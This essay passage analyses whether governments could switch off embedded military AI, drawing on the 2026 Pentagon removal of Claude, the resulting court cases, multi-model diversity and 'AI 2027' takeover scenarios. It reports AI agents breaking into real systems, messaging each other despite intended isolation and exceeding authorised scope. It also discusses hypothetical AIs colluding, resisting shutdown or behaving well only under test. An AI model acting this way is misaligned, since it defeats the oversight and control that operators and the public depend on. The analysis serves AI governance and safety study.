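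These obstacles combine. Let q be the chance that the AI will cause a catastrophe if it stays on, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of switching it off. Withdrawing is worthwhile if

q > C ÷ L

In the earlier game between two states, a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 and being left behind a loss of 40, so officials should withdraw once q passes 4%. If growing dependence doubled the loss from withdrawing (C) every year, they should withdraw only once q passed 8% after one year, 16% after two and 64% after four. Meanwhile, their estimate of q would fall if the AI behaved well. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government could become unwilling to withdraw while its engineers were still able to switch the AI off. One possible remedy is to keep C low by paying for human staff and manual controls before anyone is worried.

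### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The closest thing to a real test began as a contract dispute. Claude is a language model made by the American company Anthropic, and US defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. His objection on weapons therefore applied to present models, and a better model might have changed his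 answer.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had offered to make exceptions if officials called the company in real time to ask. A military would understandably reject that. In a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either ban it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

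On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace it. American forces attacked Iran the next day.

The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, but the Pentagon took until early October, more than a month past its deadline. The BBC report *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with the matter who said the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Analysts relied on it to sort through large amounts of intelligence, and officials often used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who also worked on the aircraft experiments,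 said the delay shows that these systems are "not just plug and play". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* separately confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped.

Sources disagree about how far Claude has been removed from Pentagon systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources describe Claude as embedded in Maven and still widely used. They may have been describing remaining uses that Michael didn't count. But if Michael was mistaken, the Pentagon's technology chief didn't know which AI was running on its main intelligence platform, which would be a bad position to start an emergency shutdown from.

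In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, bureaucracy is still slowing the Pentagon's adoption of OpenBrain's models in late 2026. In reality, bureaucracy seems to have slowed the removal of Claude, which the Pentagon was already using. The seven months don't show how fast the military could act in an emergency, because nobody thought Claude was about to attack anyone, and officials had a war to fight and little reason to hurry.

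Still, the episode counts against the sixth premise. A government removed a deeply embedded AI in the middle of a war, despite some disruption, because it didn't want a company limiting what the military could do. The government had the political will, but conditions were also about as easy as they could be. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move, whereas a misaligned AI could have used the seven months' notice to try to prevent it. The Pentagon also replaced Claude with other AI models. If it distrusted all of them, it would have to do without AI, which it has not tried.

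### How far a supplier can act as a brake

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on the military's use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter the model or shut it down once the military had it. A supplier in this position can refuse to sell the next model, but it can't stop the military from misusing the current one or fix a misalignment it discovers after delivery.

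The same arrangement has the advantage of giving people regular chances to reject a new model. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, so an update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each replacement before approving it. Agent-2, an earlier model in *AI 2027*, gets new weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) every day, so testers would always be behind. The military's tests compare a model's answers to realistic prompts with answers from earlier models and from people. These tests should catch many faults but, like the directive's tests, not a model that deliberately behaves well while being tested.

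Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing before punishing it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In the original memorandum, Michael had warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a system that the military couldn't inspect. If that warning was reasonable, it applies to Claude's replacements too.

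The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in service. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

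The rulings differ mainly because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, while the appeals court read the other law as requiring none. The dissenting judge thought both laws required one. Under the majority's reading, a government worried about misalignment could perhaps exclude a model that seemed likely to work against its users without having to show that the developer meant harm.

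On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). So the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work for now, and the California ruling against the wider restrictions still stands.

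Other laboratories took the business, with Google, xAI and OpenAI signing Pentagon contracts during the dispute, MyJoyOnline reports. Hegseth had ordered in January that every military AI contract must permit "any lawful use", so these companies presumably agreed to that. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with a "safety layer". Amodei told his staff that this layer was "safety theater", but he was talking about a competitor at a bad time for his own company. A contract that permits any lawful use doesn't rule out autonomous weapons, because American policy allows them if the right officials approve.

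A single company can therefore delay a handover by a few months and make the public aware of it, but it can't prevent one while its competitors are willing to sell. If every leading laboratory had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel a company. The dispute probably makes that less likely to happen in future. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban. There is also a serious case that elected governments, not technology executives, should decide how an army fights. Someone worried about takeover might want safeguards that don't depend on a company's consent, such as the Senate's proposed limits on AI in planning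 attacks.

### One AI or many

The takeover accounts depend on one AI, or several in agreement, controlling both command and production. Real armed forces divide that control. They buy from many companies, run their systems on separate networks, keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with people, and still consist mostly of human soldiers. An AI that rebelled in one part of such a force would have to fight the rest of it. Even the Pentagon's office software is fragmented. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or put the AI inside an email inbox. The missing features waste the official's time, but they also restrict what a misaligned model could do there.

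The usual reply is that many suppliers may depend on a few underlying models, and the Pentagon's account supports this. Michael said that before the dispute the department was "solely reliant on one model", and called this a mistake. A list of contractors would have been misleading, because defence companies had built Claude into their own products.

The Pentagon now uses several models, as NSPM-11 requires. Michael mainly wants several because the leading company changes every month or so, and he wants access to whichever is ahead. This is sensible purchasing, but if every unit switched to the leading model each time, they could all end up on the same one again. To protect against a takeover, the military would have to keep some units on models that aren't the best available.

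Using several models instead of one makes it less likely that all of them will rebel, but more likely that at least one will. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. The chance that all three are misaligned is 0.2³, or 0.8%, but the chance of at least one misaligned model rises from 20% to about 49%. Using several models is therefore safer if the loyal systems can contain the disloyal one, but more dangerous if one rogue model could do irreparable damage, for instance by starting a war. If the companies that make the three models train them in similar ways, so that one flaw affects them all, the chance that all three are misaligned could be close to 20%.

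*AI 2027* answers the point about diversity with a scenario in which Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, which run their countries' most important networks, make a secret treaty. Such a bargain would be harder for five or six models on unconnected networks to reach, because they would first need a way to communicate.

Current practice looks far from giving an AI control of everything, but the takeover scenarios don't require that, since a few battalions can be enough for a coup. Human soldiers would be an obstacle to an AI only if they knew something was wrong and their orders, maps and radios didn't all pass through its software.

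### The warnings of 2026

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people see warning signs and carry on. Events in 2026 offer some evidence of how people respond to real ones. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They all came from one developer, so this isn't evidence that rival AIs would strike a bargain, but it is a reason not to assume AIs are isolated just because someone ordered it. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured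 tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI reacted by pausing part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents had probed US government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI stopped despite having competitors, which is better than OpenBrain manages in the race ending, where a committee keeps using Agent-4 because a competitor is two months behind.

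The government's main response was the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Its reported terms cover how the companies govern themselves and do not limit what the military may delegate. Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. After one of two White House meetings that week, Amodei said that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion", MyJoyOnline reports.

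There is no public sign that the incidents slowed any military deployment. Two people familiar with the military's use of OpenAI's tools told the BBC that some departments adopted them more widely during these months. Hegseth issued a memo on faster weapons reviews the day before the accord and announced the Autonomous Warfare Command the day after it. The Pentagon may have tightened its safeguards in secret, and its models may differ from the ones that misbehaved. But the only AI it is known to have withdrawn in 2026 was Claude, and it did so because the developer wanted to restrict Claude's use.

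Developers treated the incidents as reasons to stop and check, while the military kept deploying AI. The military's response fits the scenarios better. A pause in training delays the next model but doesn't affect copies already running on military networks, so a developer's caution wouldn't by itself undo a handover.

The incidents are weaker evidence about an AI like Agent-5. People noticed these agents because the agents broke into real systems and left traces that investigators could follow. None of them commanded armed forces, so stopping them meant losing some training time and delaying a product. A more capable AI might show no sign of a problem until stopping it meant grounding the air force, and officials who had acted sensibly in 2026 could still hesitate then. They might hesitate less if they had agreed beforehand not to put a system into service unless it reliably stays within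 its authorised scope, which is similar to the rule OpenAI seems to have applied to its release.
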